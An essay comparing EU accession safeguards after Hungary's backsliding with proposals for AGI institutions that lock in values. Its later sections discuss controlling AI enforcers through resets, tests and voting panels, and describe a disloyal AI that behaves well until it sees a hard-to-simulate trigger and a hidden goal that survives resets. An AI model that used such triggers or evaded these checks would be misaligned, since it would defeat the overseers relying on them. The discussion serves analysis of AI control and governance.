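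Article 49 of the Treaty on European Union allows any European state to apply for membership if it respects the values listed in Article 2, such as democracy, equality and the rule of law, and is committed to promoting them. Every member government has to agree, the European Parliament has to consent, and every member state has to ratify the accession treaty, so a single member can delay a candidate for years. Meanwhile, the European Commission, the EU's executive, reviews the candidate's laws chapter by chapter. Montenegro, the most advanced candidate, had provisionally closed 21 of its 33 chapters by October 2026. According to Mediafax's *Zece ani de probă*, it has been negotiating for longer than any country that has joined.

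The EU loses most of this leverage on the day a country joins. A member can choose to leave, but the others cannot expel it. Lawyers use the term "Copenhagen dilemma" for the EU's inability to enforce its founding values on existing members, and *Opening the door to solving the 'Copenhagen dilemma'?* uses the term too.

### Who passed the test in Hungary

Hungary began negotiating to join the EU in March 1998 under a Socialist prime minister, Gyula Horn. Viktor Orbán replaced him that July, and his government conducted most of the negotiations before losing the 2002 election. Another Socialist-led government, under Péter Medgyessy, concluded them that December. In a 2003 referendum, 84% of voters approved membership, though fewer than half of the electorate turned out. Medgyessy's government was still in office when Hungary joined on 1 May 2004. The European Commission's annual reports found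 throughout that Hungary met the political criteria for membership.

Orbán returned to power in 2010, when his alliance won 53% of the vote and 68% of the seats, enough to change the constitution without any other party's support. Within a year it had adopted a new one. It also narrowed the powers of the constitutional court, set up a media regulator whose members all came from the governing side, and lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that the sudden change in the retirement age was unlawful age discrimination, but by then others had filled many of the posts. In 2014, helped by a new electoral law, the alliance won two-thirds of the seats with 45% of the list vote. That summer Orbán said in a speech that he was building an "illiberal state".

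The simplest description of Hungary's departure from EU values is that a later government caused it. Different ministers had signed the accession treaty in 2003, and nobody could have held them responsible then for a parliament elected in 2010. But Viktor Orbán, who led the later government, had also governed Hungary for four of the years in which the Commission was examining it, so the examiners had already dealt with him.

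Orbán's values may have changed. His party, Fidesz, began in 1988 as a liberal youth movement and had moved to the right by the mid-1990s. In the 2014 speech he argued that the financial crisis of 2008 had shown that liberal states were falling behind in global competition. If that was his reason, he changed his mind after Hungary joined. It is harder to show that Hungarian voters' values changed too. The Socialists had ruined their reputation in 2006, when a recording leaked in which their prime minister admitted lying about the economy to win an election. Many people who voted against them in 2010 were probably not voting against independent courts, and Fidesz had not campaigned on a new constitution.

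Showing that Hungary was insincere when it joined would require evidence from before May 2004, and there is only a little. During Orbán's first term, critics complained that he let parliament sit only every third week and filled the supervisory boards of public broadcasters with his own side's nominees. This resembles what he did later, but it was much milder, and the Commission knew about it. In September 2009, several months before he regained power, Orbán told supporters that he hoped a single dominant political force would govern for the next 15 to 20 years. This is stronger evidence of a plan, but it dates from more than five years after accession. Using it to infer his intentions in 2000 would be the kind of reasoning that the American Supreme Court rejected in Baumgartner's case. Orbán was also in opposition when Hungary signed the treaty, so even proof of his insincerity would not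 show that the government that signed it was lying.

Hungary is therefore best described as having changed under a later government, whose leader's values had probably drifted. Nothing suggests that anyone arranged before Hungary joined for it to revert afterwards.

### The Hungarian government's defense

Orbán's government denied that it had abandoned the EU's values. It noted that voters had re-elected it three times, that parliament had passed the disputed laws by the proper procedures, and that it had amended several of them after the Commission complained. In his 2014 speech, Orbán said an illiberal state did not reject freedom and other basic liberal values, but would not make liberalism its organizing principle. In 2018 he told the European Parliament that it was insulting the Hungarian people and punishing them for refusing to become a country of migrants.

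The government also argued in court that "the rule of law" was too vague to be a basis for sanctions. This argument has some merit, because neither the Copenhagen criteria nor Article 2 specifies how a country should appoint judges or how many seats a party should get for 45% of the vote. The argument about elections is weaker but also has some merit. International observers found that Orbán's opponents did not compete on equal terms in 2022, but he lost in 2026 and left office, which he would not have done in a full dictatorship. His election victories still do not excuse what he did to the courts, because independent courts limit what a majority can do, and Hungary had accepted such limits when it joined.

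### Article 7 and the need for unanimity

The EU already had a procedure for members that violate its values. Under Article 7 of the treaty, four-fifths of the member governments can declare a clear risk of a serious breach, which amounts to a formal warning. Taking away a country's vote is much harder, because all the other governments must first agree that it has committed a serious and persistent breach. At least 72% of those governments, representing at least 65% of their combined population, can then suspend some of the country's rights, including its vote.

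The Commission started the Article 7 procedure against Poland in December 2017. The European Parliament started it against Hungary in September 2018, by 448 votes to 197 with 48 abstentions. Hungary sued, arguing that the abstentions should have counted, which would have left the resolution short of the required two-thirds, but it lost in 2021. The governments held hearings for years without voting on whether either country was at risk of seriously breaching the EU's values. Neither country lost its voting rights, largely because each was ready to veto sanctions against the other, as Newsbeast's *«Όχι άλλος Όρμπαν» στην ΕΕ* explains.

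A single government committed to protecting a member state can block any sanction that requires unanimity, but unanimity is hard to reach even without such an ally. If each of the 26 other governments independently has a 95% chance of supporting a sanction, the chance that all of them do is 0.95 to the power 26, or about 26%.

Article 7 appears to have changed little, if anything, in Hungary's conduct. The government kept its vote and went on passing disputed laws, including one in 2021 that restricted what minors could see or read about homosexuality. The Commission ended the Article 7 procedure against Poland in May 2024, after Polish voters had replaced the government.

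### A duty not to regress

The Court of Justice took another approach in April 2021, when it ruled in a case brought by Repubblika, a Maltese association that had challenged the prime minister's power over the appointment of judges. The Court reasoned that the EU consists of states that joined freely and committed themselves to its values, and that a member has to keep respecting those values to enjoy its rights under the treaties. The values tested at admission therefore remain a legal duty after joining, and a member may not change its laws in a way that reduces the protection of the rule of law.

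Malta nevertheless won because it had increased its judges' protection in 2016, 12 years after joining, by setting up a committee to assess candidates for judgeships. The rule compares a country with its own past, so a country that joined with weak courts may keep them. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2021) traces the idea to an earlier opinion on judicial independence, which held that a country that has reached a certain level of protection should not erode the guarantees that produced it. On that view, every improvement raises the minimum for later governments.

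A rule of this kind lets a country improve on what it was when it joined, so it avoids one danger of holding people to their earlier values. But someone has to decide which changes are improvements. Hungary's new government has used its constitutional majority for what Il Foglio's *Funds released to Hungary* (2026) calls a "de-Orbanisation" of key institutions. Removing officials whom Orbán entrenched may make those institutions more independent, but he also used a constitutional majority to replace people he didn't want.

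The judgment gave lawyers a better argument but did not strengthen the Court's penalties. The Court can fine a country that ignores its rulings, but it cannot take away the country's vote. It relied on the judgment that July when it ruled against Poland's disciplinary system for judges. Rossi (2025) applied the principle to the Commission's case over Hungary's 2021 law and argued that respect for Article 2 is an essential requirement of membership. Schuler and Harvey (2025), in *A New Approach to Constitutional Crisis Prevention?*, consider whether members also have a positive duty to act before any damage happens. The judgment alone had no visible effect in Hungary, which made its most substantial concessions when money was at stake.

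### Freezing the money

In 2018 the Commission proposed making EU funds conditional on the rule of law. According to *Case C-156/21 Hung. v. Eur. Parl. & Council*, the member governments' legal service objected that this would create a procedure parallel to Article 7. The version they adopted in December 2020, Regulation 2020/2092, is narrower. The Commission must show that a breach of the rule of law affects the EU's budget, or seriously risks affecting it, in a sufficiently direct way. A qualified majority of governments, normally 55% of the member states with 65% of the EU's population, can then suspend payments, so a single ally of the state concerned cannot block the decision.

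Hungary and Poland challenged the regulation. Poland argued, among other things, that it treated member states unequally, failed to respect their national identities and created legal uncertainty. The European Court of Justice (2022) dismissed both cases in February 2022. That December, EU governments suspended 55% of the money in three of Hungary's regional development programs, or €6.3 billion, citing corruption risks, conflicts of interest and irregularities in public procurement. They also barred universities run by certain public-interest trusts from new grants under Erasmus+, the student exchange program, and Horizon Europe, which funds research.

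The sum was about 4% of Hungary's annual output. Hungary has permanently lost some of it, because suspended money expires if the suspension lasts too long. About €1 billion expired at the end of 2024. A similar loss a year later would account for most of the difference between the original €6.3 billion and the €4.2 billion that remained in 2026.

In response, Orbán's government set up an Integrity Authority to oversee EU spending. In 2023 it also gave judges more say in running the courts, to unlock other funds under separate rules. The Commission released €10.2 billion of those funds that December. The next day Orbán left the room at a summit so that the other leaders could open accession talks with Ukraine, which he opposed. Whether or not there was a deal, the timing shows the problem with withholding money from a government that has a veto, since it can use the veto to get the money back.

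The regulation also protects only the EU budget, not all the values in Article 2. It can be used against a rigged public contract, but not against an unfair electoral law, which affects EU money too indirectly. The people who lose grants may also have little influence over the government. Students and researchers at the excluded universities, for example, lost access to grants because of a trust system they had not designed.

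### A new government and the released billions

On 12 April 2026, the Tisza party of Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider, ended Orbán's 16 years in power and won enough seats to change the constitution. Magyar had campaigned on a promise to unlock the EU money, according to Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană deblochează 4,2 miliarde de euro pentru Ungaria*. By the end of May, he and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had agreed on terms for releasing €16.4 billion. Hungary had to meet 27 main targets and more than 100 others. *EU unlocks billions in funds for Hungary after reform progress* (Pala, 2026) quotes Magyar as saying that "just a few weeks were enough" for an agreement that his predecessor had long failed to reach.

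Hungary joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates crimes against the EU's budget, and agreed to close the public-interest trusts. Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană propune deblocarea a 4,2 miliarde de euro* lists other reforms that the Commission credited, such as a system of asset declarations, wider judicial review of prosecutors' decisions and stronger powers for the Integrity Authority that Orbán had set up under pressure. Euronews' *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn* (2026) reports that the member governments ended the 2022 measures on 13 October. Another €2 billion remained blocked that autumn over asylum, academic freedom and the 2021 law. Hungary promised to deal with these issues by the end of the year.

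The new laws have had little time to work. Three members of the European Parliament visited Budapest shortly before the funds were released. One of them reported in *Ungarn erfüllt Bedingungen für Freigabe von EU-Milliarden* (Freund, 2026) that Hungary largely met the conditions, but that it was not yet clear whether the changes would take effect in practice.

It is unclear how much the frozen funds contributed to Orbán's defeat. They let Magyar make a promise that Orbán could not easily match, and they may have lost Orbán votes by hurting the economy. But he won comfortably in April 2022, when the EU was already withholding pandemic recovery money, and voters in 2026 had many other reasons to want a change after 16 years. The EU's conditions on funding won limited concessions from a government that disliked them and rapid reform from one that had campaigned on meeting them.

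If the EU had been able to expel Hungary in 2018, it might have lost a member that in 2026 elected a government the EU could work with. Suspending part of a grant, rather than revoking all of it, gives the holder a chance to change back. A rule for distributing galaxies could do the same if someone could still withhold part of the grant, though a faction that holds no elections might never change back.

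### Probation for Montenegro

Earlier accession treaties had safeguards too, but they concerned the economy, the internal market and justice. Mediafax's *UE vrea să evite un nou „caz Ungaria”* notes that the safeguards for the countries that joined in 2004 lasted three years and had little effect. After Romania and Bulgaria joined in 2007, the Commission kept monitoring their court reforms and did not formally close that program until September 2023.

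On 6 October 2026, the Commission proposed stronger safeguards. Marta Kos, the commissioner for enlargement, said the aim was to have "no more Viktor Orbáns". A new member would have full voting rights from the start, but for 15 years the other governments could quickly suspend those rights or cut off funds if it seriously violated EU values or the duty of sincere cooperation. The Commission also wanted to extend the older, sector-specific safeguards from three years to 15.

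According to Antena 3's *Prima țară care ar putea fi supusă unei perioade de probă*, the draft gave an accused member at least two weeks to respond. The Commission's proposed sanction would then take effect within two weeks unless a qualified majority of governments rejected or amended it. Leaving aside the population requirement, an ordinary qualified majority needs 15 of the 27 current members to vote in favor, whereas the draft would require 15 votes to stop the sanction. The Commission could therefore succeed if 13 governments supported the sanction or abstained.

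Ireland, which held the rotating presidency, proposed a compromise of ten years of probation, with a possible extension of five, and an ordinary vote for any sanction. Governments broadly supported this in November. In its next draft, the Commission accepted the shorter period but kept the reversed vote. It also added monitoring after accession, which Germany, France and the Netherlands had requested, as described in Euronews' *Commission wants to keep monitoring Montenegro after it joins the EU* (2026). Seven governments that favor admitting the western Balkan countries, including Italy and Austria, doubted that monitoring would add much to the checks that already apply to every member. They also thought the reversed vote would give the Commission too much power. At the end of November, Ireland was still looking for a compromise.

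The length of the probation matters because backsliding can start late. If the countries that joined on 1 May 2004 had been on probation, it would have covered only some of the events that led to these proposals:

| Event | Years after accession | Within 10 years? | Within 15 years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbán returns to power (May 2010) | 6.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Orbán's "illiberal state" speech (July 2014) | 10.2 | No | Yes |
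| Law and Justice takes over in Poland (November 2015) | 11.5 | No | Yes |
| European Parliament starts Article 7 against Hungary (September 2018) | 14.4 | No | Yes |
| Governments freeze €6.3 billion (December 2022) | 18.6 | No | No |

The EU might have acted sooner with a faster procedure, but a ten-year probation would have ended before Law and Justice began its attack on the Polish courts. A time limit makes most sense if the risk of change falls as membership becomes routine, and Hungary and Poland offer little evidence that it does. A government that resents the rules can also wait for the probation to end.

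### Second-class members

The main objection to the clauses is that they would make new members second-class. Spieker (2026), in *Preparing for a Wider (But More Unequal) Union*, describes them as a version of Article 7 for latecomers, with a broader scope and lower thresholds. He doubts that an accession treaty can lawfully introduce them, and argues that they violate the equality of member states and the equality of EU citizens that underlies it. If Montenegro and an older member weakened their courts in the same way, Montenegrins could lose their country's vote while the older member's citizens kept theirs. Orbán's Hungary inspired the clauses, but they would not have applied to it because they cover only new members.

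Candidates have no real say in the terms. Montenegro can accept them or give up on joining, as Vesti.bg's *ЕС затяга правилата за новите членки* points out. Petar Marković, Montenegro's ambassador to the EU, supports safeguards in principle. In Euronews' *Safeguards for new EU members need objective criteria, Montenegro's ambassador says* (2026), he asks for objective criteria agreed before accession and notes that the Commission already rates Montenegro above some members on rule-of-law reforms.

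Díez Sánchez (2026), in *Wider Always Meant Unequal*, replies that enlargement has always produced lasting inequalities between old and new members, and that the Court has endorsed some of them. For example, for up to seven years older members could keep out workers from the countries that joined in 2004, and farmers in those countries at first got a quarter of the direct payments that farmers in older member states received. But those rules limited what new members gained from the EU's markets and budget, whereas a suspended vote would leave a country subject to laws it had no part in making. The existence of past inequalities also does not show that adding new ones would be fair.

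Kos answers by pointing to the time limit, since she accepts that a permanent clause would create first- and second-class members. The stronger reply is that without any clause, governments that fear another Orbán can refuse to admit a country, because all 27 members have to agree. Subotić argues in *Towards a New Generation of Safeguard Clauses* (2026) that safeguards let the EU admit newcomers without undue delay and still keep them in check afterwards. Montenegro may be better off as a member whose vote can be suspended than outside the EU.

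Supporters can also argue that the admission test means little if the grant is irrevocable, because the government being tested may be gone within a few years. In Hungary's case, no interview with Medgyessy's ministers in 2003 could have revealed what a different parliament would do in 2011. If the grant is revocable, the EU can respond to what the later government does without having to prove that the earlier one lied, whereas American prosecutors must prove a lie before they can take away citizenship.

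This is a good argument for making every member's rights revocable, not just those of new members, since voters in France or Italy can also elect a government that weakens the courts. But older members would have to agree. Changing Article 7 requires every member to ratify a new treaty, including any that expect to be its targets, whereas a candidate will accept almost anything to get in. Equal treatment is possible, at least for funding, since the 2020 regulation applies to every member. That may not last, because Italy's government has called for an end to rule-of-law conditions in the EU's 2028–2034 budget.

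If the clauses apply only to newcomers, much depends on what can trigger them. A country that breaks up an independent court departs from the values it professed when it joined, but one that vetoes a policy most other members want is exercising a right of membership. The duty of sincere cooperation is so broad that, according to critics cited in Vesti.bg's *ЕС променя правилата за Черна гора*, larger countries could use it to pressure small ones that are only defending their interests. The governments judging a newcomer would often be ones whose policies it had blocked. EPC's *Safeguards and post-accession conditionality for Montenegro* recommends reversible measures limited to particular policy areas, such as tighter checks on public contracts or temporary exclusion from a funding program. If a new member could lose its vote only for attacking courts, elections or the press, and an ordinary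 majority had to approve the removal, it would still be free to disagree with the others about Ukraine, migration or the budget.

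## AI institutions designed to hold a bargain fixed

The EU's safeguards for Montenegro would rely on other governments to apply them, and those governments change at elections too. Any group of people that enforces a bargain has this problem, because its members die, retire or change their minds. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could solve it, if it is developed. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do any relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. It argues that people could use AGI to store a detailed set of values without losing any of it, and to build institutions that would pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

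They claim only that this is feasible. They say little about how likely it is and warn that locking in bad values could be catastrophic.

Earlier regimes meant to last forever failed for ordinary reasons. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years because Germany lost a war. Leaders die and their successors have other ideas, which the economist Bryan Caplan considers by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. New technology can favor new values, as the printing press helped Protestantism. Soldiers sometimes join a rebellion. A world government run by loyal AI systems would have no foreign enemies, aging leaders or mutinous troops. Death may matter less than expected, though. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged.

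### Storing values in a mind

People who want to influence the distant future usually write something down. The Bible has had great influence, but nobody can ask its writers about new issues such as gene editing. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing a mind that people can consult. It could be a detailed computer copy of a human brain, or an AI that has spent a long time asking the founders how to handle difficult cases. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court.

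A stored mind is a very large file, and files get damaged. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and correct any that differ from the majority. Calculations can be protected similarly by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common answer. The number of machines needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation of a trillion steps needs about twice as many machines per step as one of a million. If the copies are on different continents, or eventually different planets, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

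Finnveden and colleagues consider this part of their argument solid. But error correction only protects values from damage, and an AI that enforces a bargain also has to learn about the world. If its goals were stored separately from its knowledge, it could learn without changing them. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and experiments in which narrow training changed a language model's general behavior suggest that the same is true of today's AI.

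### Resets and repeated tests

To limit drift, the institution would give as little power as possible to systems that have been learning for a long time. In a hard case, it would brief a fresh copy of the original mind, which has had no earlier chance to drift, and follow that copy's ruling. Because the ruling could depend on how the facts are presented, the institution would start several copies, brief each one differently and have them discuss the case.

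Other systems do the everyday work and are built to want whatever the original would recommend. The institution can reset many of them often. Resetting a system that has spent years researching a problem would erase that work, so copies of it that have spent much less time on the problem must approve each new design. All the systems also face repeated tests, including simulated crises in which they could betray the institution.

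Some situations are hard to simulate but easy for an AI to recognize. For example, it is practically impossible today to find the two prime factors of a sufficiently large number, but easy to check them. A disloyal AI could behave well until it saw the factors of one particular number, and testers who didn't know those factors could never trigger the bad behavior. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising an AI whenever it meets a recognizably unprecedented input.

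Resets protect against value drift, but not against misrepresentation or planned reversion. If the original mind had a hidden goal of changing its behavior on a certain date, every fresh copy would have the same goal, and error correction would preserve it.

### Three copies and a vote

Finnveden and colleagues also suggest having several AI systems judge a question separately and taking a majority vote. Suppose three copies each give the wrong answer 1% of the time, independently of one another. The majority is wrong if two or three of them are wrong, which has a probability of

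3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298,

or about 0.03%. With five copies it is about 0.001%. Over a million cases, a single judge would make 10,000 mistakes, a panel of three about 300, and a panel of five about ten.

These figures assume the copies make mistakes independently. Suppose each copy is wrong 1% of the time, but a tenth of its mistakes have a cause that misleads all the copies. The majority of three is then wrong about 0.12% of the time, four times as often as before, and adding more copies cannot bring this below 0.1%. If every mistake has a shared cause, the majority is wrong 1% of the time, the same as a single copy.

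Copies of the same mind are likely to make many of the same mistakes because they have the same training. An argument that persuades one will probably persuade the others. Briefing the copies differently only helps with mistakes that come from the briefing. The institution could appoint judges with different designs, but then they might disagree about what the founders meant.

Finnveden and colleagues propose voting as a remedy only for drift that is effectively random. They say the institution could use simpler AI systems to recognize any argument that reliably corrupts the judges and keep the judges from seeing it. If drift were a serious enough concern, the institution could stop all philosophical inquiry, both internally and in the rest of the world. Its values might then survive even if they made no sense, because nobody would be examining them.

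### An enforcer that rivals build together

Most of *AGI and Lock-in* is about an institution that already dominates the world, but the paper also suggests that rivals with different values could agree on a compromise and jointly design an AI with that compromise as its goal. They would then give the AI enough power, including military power, to enforce the compromise.

Tomasik's deep ecologists and animal welfarists, for example, would each get 60 from their compromise. Suppose that a century later the ecologists have grown stronger and have an 80% chance of winning a war. Victory is worth 100 to them, so breaking the deal is worth 80 on average, and they attack. If a jointly built enforcer cuts their chance of winning to 20%, attacking is worth only 20 on average, and they do better by keeping the deal. This remains true even if they have come to hate the compromise or everyone who agreed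 to it has died, as long as they still prefer 60 to a 20% chance of 100.

The paperclip and thumbtack maximizers in the story by Miller and colleagues wrote their alliance into their own goals, and a stronger AI then pressured both into changing those goals. A joint enforcer is a third agent whose goal is to uphold the bargain, so the bargain no longer depends on what either side later wants, but it does depend on the enforcer keeping that goal.

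Screening the enforcer should be easier than screening a rival. A faction may have good reasons to hide its code, but both sides can inspect the enforcer while they build it. Finnveden and colleagues also think the enforcer would be easier than most AIs to align, or give the intended goals. It needs only human-level ability. It can be slow and expensive if nobody is allowed to build a competitor, and small errors in its values may not matter. For example, an AI that enforces a weapons ban might judge some borderline cases differently from its designers and still stop every flagrant violation.

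The parties still need to verify that the AI has the agreed goal, that neither side has slipped in a bias through the training data, and that the machines in use are running the version they inspected. Forethought adds that two countries with such a treaty would have to verify that all military and law-enforcement AIs and robots on both sides would obey it, since a secret robot army could defeat the enforcer. MacAskill thinks future methods for understanding neural networks could make this verification possible, at least in principle.

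According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, early discussions of AI safety often assumed that advanced systems would have fairly elegant designs. Such systems could check each other's source code or let a trusted third party do it. The neural networks that developers actually build are harder to check. *Law-Following AI 3* suggests that a neutral inspector, bound by confidentiality, could examine the finished AI agents and how each side developed them.

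*Treaty-Following AI* describes an arrangement in which each state keeps its own AI agents but builds them to refuse any instruction that would breach a designated treaty. This requires no common army, but each state must be sure that the others have no secret AI agents without the restriction. Governments are at an early stage with this. In 2026 the Institute for Progress was still recommending that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures.

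### Who can switch the enforcer off

The builders also have to decide who, if anyone, can disable the enforcer. Suppose there are two sides, and each has a 30% chance of coming to want out of the bargain within a century. The chance that somebody ends it depends on who has the switch:

| Who can switch it off | The sides change independently | One cause changes both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Either side alone | 51% | 30% |
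| Both sides together | 9% | 30% |
| Nobody | 0% | 0% |

An enforcer that either side can switch off alone adds little to an ordinary promise. Switching it off could instead require both sides to agree, which is the usual rule for amending a treaty. This safeguard fails when both sides change in the same direction, and the people they harm may then be outsiders. For example, if two factions had agreed not to create suffering minds and both later wanted to, they could switch off the enforcer together and create them.

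If nobody can switch the enforcer off, that danger disappears, but so does any chance of correcting a mistake. The enforcer might have misunderstood the bargain, or turn out to favor one side. A switch that works only if all sides agree to use it would help with a misunderstanding that hurt everyone, but not with favoritism, because the favored side would refuse.

People could also disable the enforcer without permission. Whoever maintains its hardware might sabotage it, and a hacker might find a flaw in its software. Finnveden and colleagues say cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about whether a dominant institution could defend itself. A hack that would do limited damage in a decentralized world might cripple a world that depended on a single institution.

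To be safe, the enforcer would have to stop anyone from building weapons that could defeat it or leaving to start a rival civilization in space. The most extreme method in the paper assigns one loyal AI to watch each person and another to watch each AI that might be disloyal. Finnveden and colleagues think a rich society could afford this. Renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour in 2022, and the price of computing has been falling for decades. They expect far less surveillance to be enough. Even so, people who accept the enforcer would be giving it the power to watch their descendants, and it may outlast their governments.

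### When the enforcer builds its replacement

An enforcer that lasts for millions of years has to replace its hardware many times, and it will probably want to improve its design. Finnveden and colleagues say it could avoid testing systems cleverer than itself by never improving its AI. It might then have to stop everyone else from building better AI. They suggest it could otherwise make each new version only slightly more capable and have several fast copies of the old version check every decision.

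Small changes can still add up. Suppose the enforcer's values are like a compass bearing, and testers miss any change of one degree or less. If each version approves the next, the enforcer could turn from north to east in 90 replacements without failing a test. MacAskill suggests reloading the original to check its successors. If the original checks each new version, no approved version can differ from it by more than one degree.

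This would also have kept the standard in New England's churches from changing along with their members, as if one founder of the Dorchester church were kept asleep and woken for every examination. But he would know less and less about the people he was examining. After a million years, the original mind would need so much explained to it that whoever did the explaining could largely decide the verdict. Giving several copies different explanations would reduce this problem, though Finnveden and colleagues admit that it might not remove all the arbitrariness.

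### Three signs of drift

A mind that learns about the world will change some of its judgments, and many of those changes will be improvements. Finnveden and colleagues ask how an institution could tell when a better-informed AI has drifted and not merely learned something. They give three reasons for suspicion:

1. The original values were so clear that any sensible listener would see that what the AI now wants contradicts them.
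2. A less-informed version of the AI, after hearing a short but faithful summary of what the better-informed one wants or how it reached its view, would be confident that it had broken a rule they never wanted broken.
3. The AI's judgment depends on things that it agrees should be irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

The second sign can mislead because a summary can make a good decision sound terrible. For example, if the less-informed version hears only that its successor approves of cutting open children's chests, it will object until it learns that the purpose is heart surgery. Finnveden and colleagues say that either the summary would have to meet a strict definition of "faithful", or the less-informed version would have to set a very high bar for concluding that its successor was wrong.

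These signs can be applied to the assembly of slaveholders, which admits only people who respect the right to own human beings. Suppose the assembly stores that value in an AI. Over the next century the AI reads what enslaved people have written, finds that it can't justify treating them differently from anyone else, and decides that slavery is wrong.

The first sign is present, because the AI now rejects a right that the founders explicitly stated. The second is present too, since an older copy would conclude that its successor had gone wrong by wanting to free the slaves. The third may be absent, because fresh copies might reach the same conclusion whatever order they heard the arguments in. Two of the three signs therefore indicate that the AI has drifted, although most people today would say it had learned something.

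The result also depends on how the founders worded their values. Suppose another assembly stored the rule that every person must be free, but wrongly believed that slaves were not fully persons. If its AI came to oppose slavery, it would be applying the same rule to a corrected fact, and the first sign would be absent. People who expect to learn more about morality therefore have a reason to store general principles and the arguments for them. But general principles give a later version of the AI more room to find excuses.

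The first two signs compare the AI's new values with its old ones, and only the third concerns how the AI reached them. Even the third can mislead, because a false but very persuasive argument might convince every copy, in any order, and look like sound reasoning. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their methods could reduce all kinds of change, including change through reflection that many people would want.

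### Whether one generation may bind the next

On 6 September 1789, Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison from Paris to ask whether one generation has the right to bind another. He thought it self-evident that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use the earth but may not burden it for later ones. He compared successive generations to independent nations. He calculated from mortality tables that more than half of the adults alive on a given day would be dead within about 19 years, so the majority that had consented to a law would be gone. He concluded that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, and that enforcing it longer was "an act of force, and not of right".

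Jefferson thought a right to repeal old laws wasn't enough, because factions, bribery and other obstacles often stop a majority from getting what it wants. A law with an expiry date, by contrast, lapses unless people pass it again.

Madison replied on 4 February 1790 that a government which kept expiring would lose public respect, encourage factions and risk leaving the country with no government. He also thought that a generation that benefits from its predecessors' improvements, or from the independence they fought for, could owe part of the cost. He argued that people tacitly consent to existing laws by living under them without objecting. Without tacit consent, even majority rule, which Jefferson's own argument relied on, would not bind anyone who came of age later.

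Jefferson's figure of 19 years depends on people dying. If advanced technology kept everyone alive and few people were born, the original majority might never disappear, and by his method a constitution could last forever. But its supporters might still change their minds, so Parfit's question about a person's later self would apply to the whole society.

Madison's argument depends on people who can object. MacAskill expects that after AGI most new beings will be AIs whose designers can choose their preferences. Parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. He points out that a dictator would not need to watch citizens designed never to rebel. Such citizens would sincerely approve of the regime, but their approval would not show that their designers had the right to bind them.

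Some constitutions try to bind later generations permanently. Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law, its constitution of 1949, forbids amendments that affect its basic principles, including human dignity, democracy and the rule of law, however large the majority. The drafters remembered 1933, when the German parliament voted by the required two-thirds majority to let Hitler's government make laws, while many of his opponents were in prison or in hiding. But Article 146 lets the German people replace the Basic Law with a new constitution, and the Federal Constitutional Court has left open whether the protected principles would still bind them if they did.

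Permanent clauses can also protect terrible things. In March 1861 the US Congress approved an amendment that would have barred any later amendment allowing Congress to abolish slavery in the states, but too few states ratified it. The two clauses are much alike as legal devices, and the reason to want only one of them is what it protects. Human judges would have enforced the slavery clause, and later generations could have replaced or defied those judges, but they could not have replaced or defied a successful AI enforcer.

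### MacAskill's paradox and Hanson's doubts

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which people can still shape but which may soon set. He worries that bad values could become permanent, but he also describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people must lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He would like humanity to spend centuries debating what is good before doing anything irreversible. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) disputes his premises that society is fairly easy to shape now and tends to become rigid later.

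MacAskill still advises against fixing too much too early. In an interview with Robert Wiblin in February 2026, he argued that fixing today's best guesses would risk locking in mistakes that nobody can see yet. A month later, finm (2026) argued in *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* that some bargains are possible only while neither side knows who will come out ahead, just as people can insure a house against lightning only before it strikes. This is a reason not to postpone every decision. The two positions are compatible if an early bargain settles who gets which resources but leaves open most of what they may do with them.

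Lock-in might also happen gradually. MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure their power for ten years and use that time to secure it for another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Seventeen rounds would cover more than a million years. If each round had a 95% chance of success, the chance of completing all 17 would be about 42%. Because each round is twice as long as the one before, this assumes that the yearly risk of losing power would roughly halve each round.

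The economist Robin Hanson doubts much of this. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that immortality doesn't make values stable. Firms, cities and nations can live almost indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't die either, but people keep changing it and it "consistently rots". A power would need both stable values and control of the world to impose its values forever. Hanson thinks only one of MacAskill's scenarios comes close, in which a single AI very quickly becomes more capable than all of humanity. He considers that unlikely, and thinks even this AI would probably meet alien competitors within about a billion years.

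Finnveden and colleagues partly answer the point about software. A program usually rots because the systems around it change, even though the stored copy can stay exactly the same. Resets would preserve the original mind, but that mind would still have to make sense of an increasingly unfamiliar world. Hanson is right that immortality is not enough, and much of *AGI and Lock-in* is about what else an institution would need.

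Hanson's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a central power strong enough to protect centuries of reflection, or to limit competition between countries, could itself cause the lock-in that MacAskill fears. A joint enforcer carries the same risk, because an AI with enough weapons to protect a modest compromise has enough to impose something much worse if its goals are wrong or somebody seizes control of it.

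Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, agrees with Hanson that competition between societies might still cause change after technology had removed most other causes. That competition could end if one power got far ahead, if the great powers divided up the galaxy, or if settlements in space proved much easier to defend than to attack. He also argues that lock-in becomes more likely as time passes, because a society that stays open can still choose lock-in later and may then never reopen. If the chance were one in 1,000 each year, the probability of lock-in within 5,000 years would be over 99%. But this assumes that permanent lock-in is possible, which Hanson doubts, and Karnofsky says he is "far from confident" in his own reasoning.

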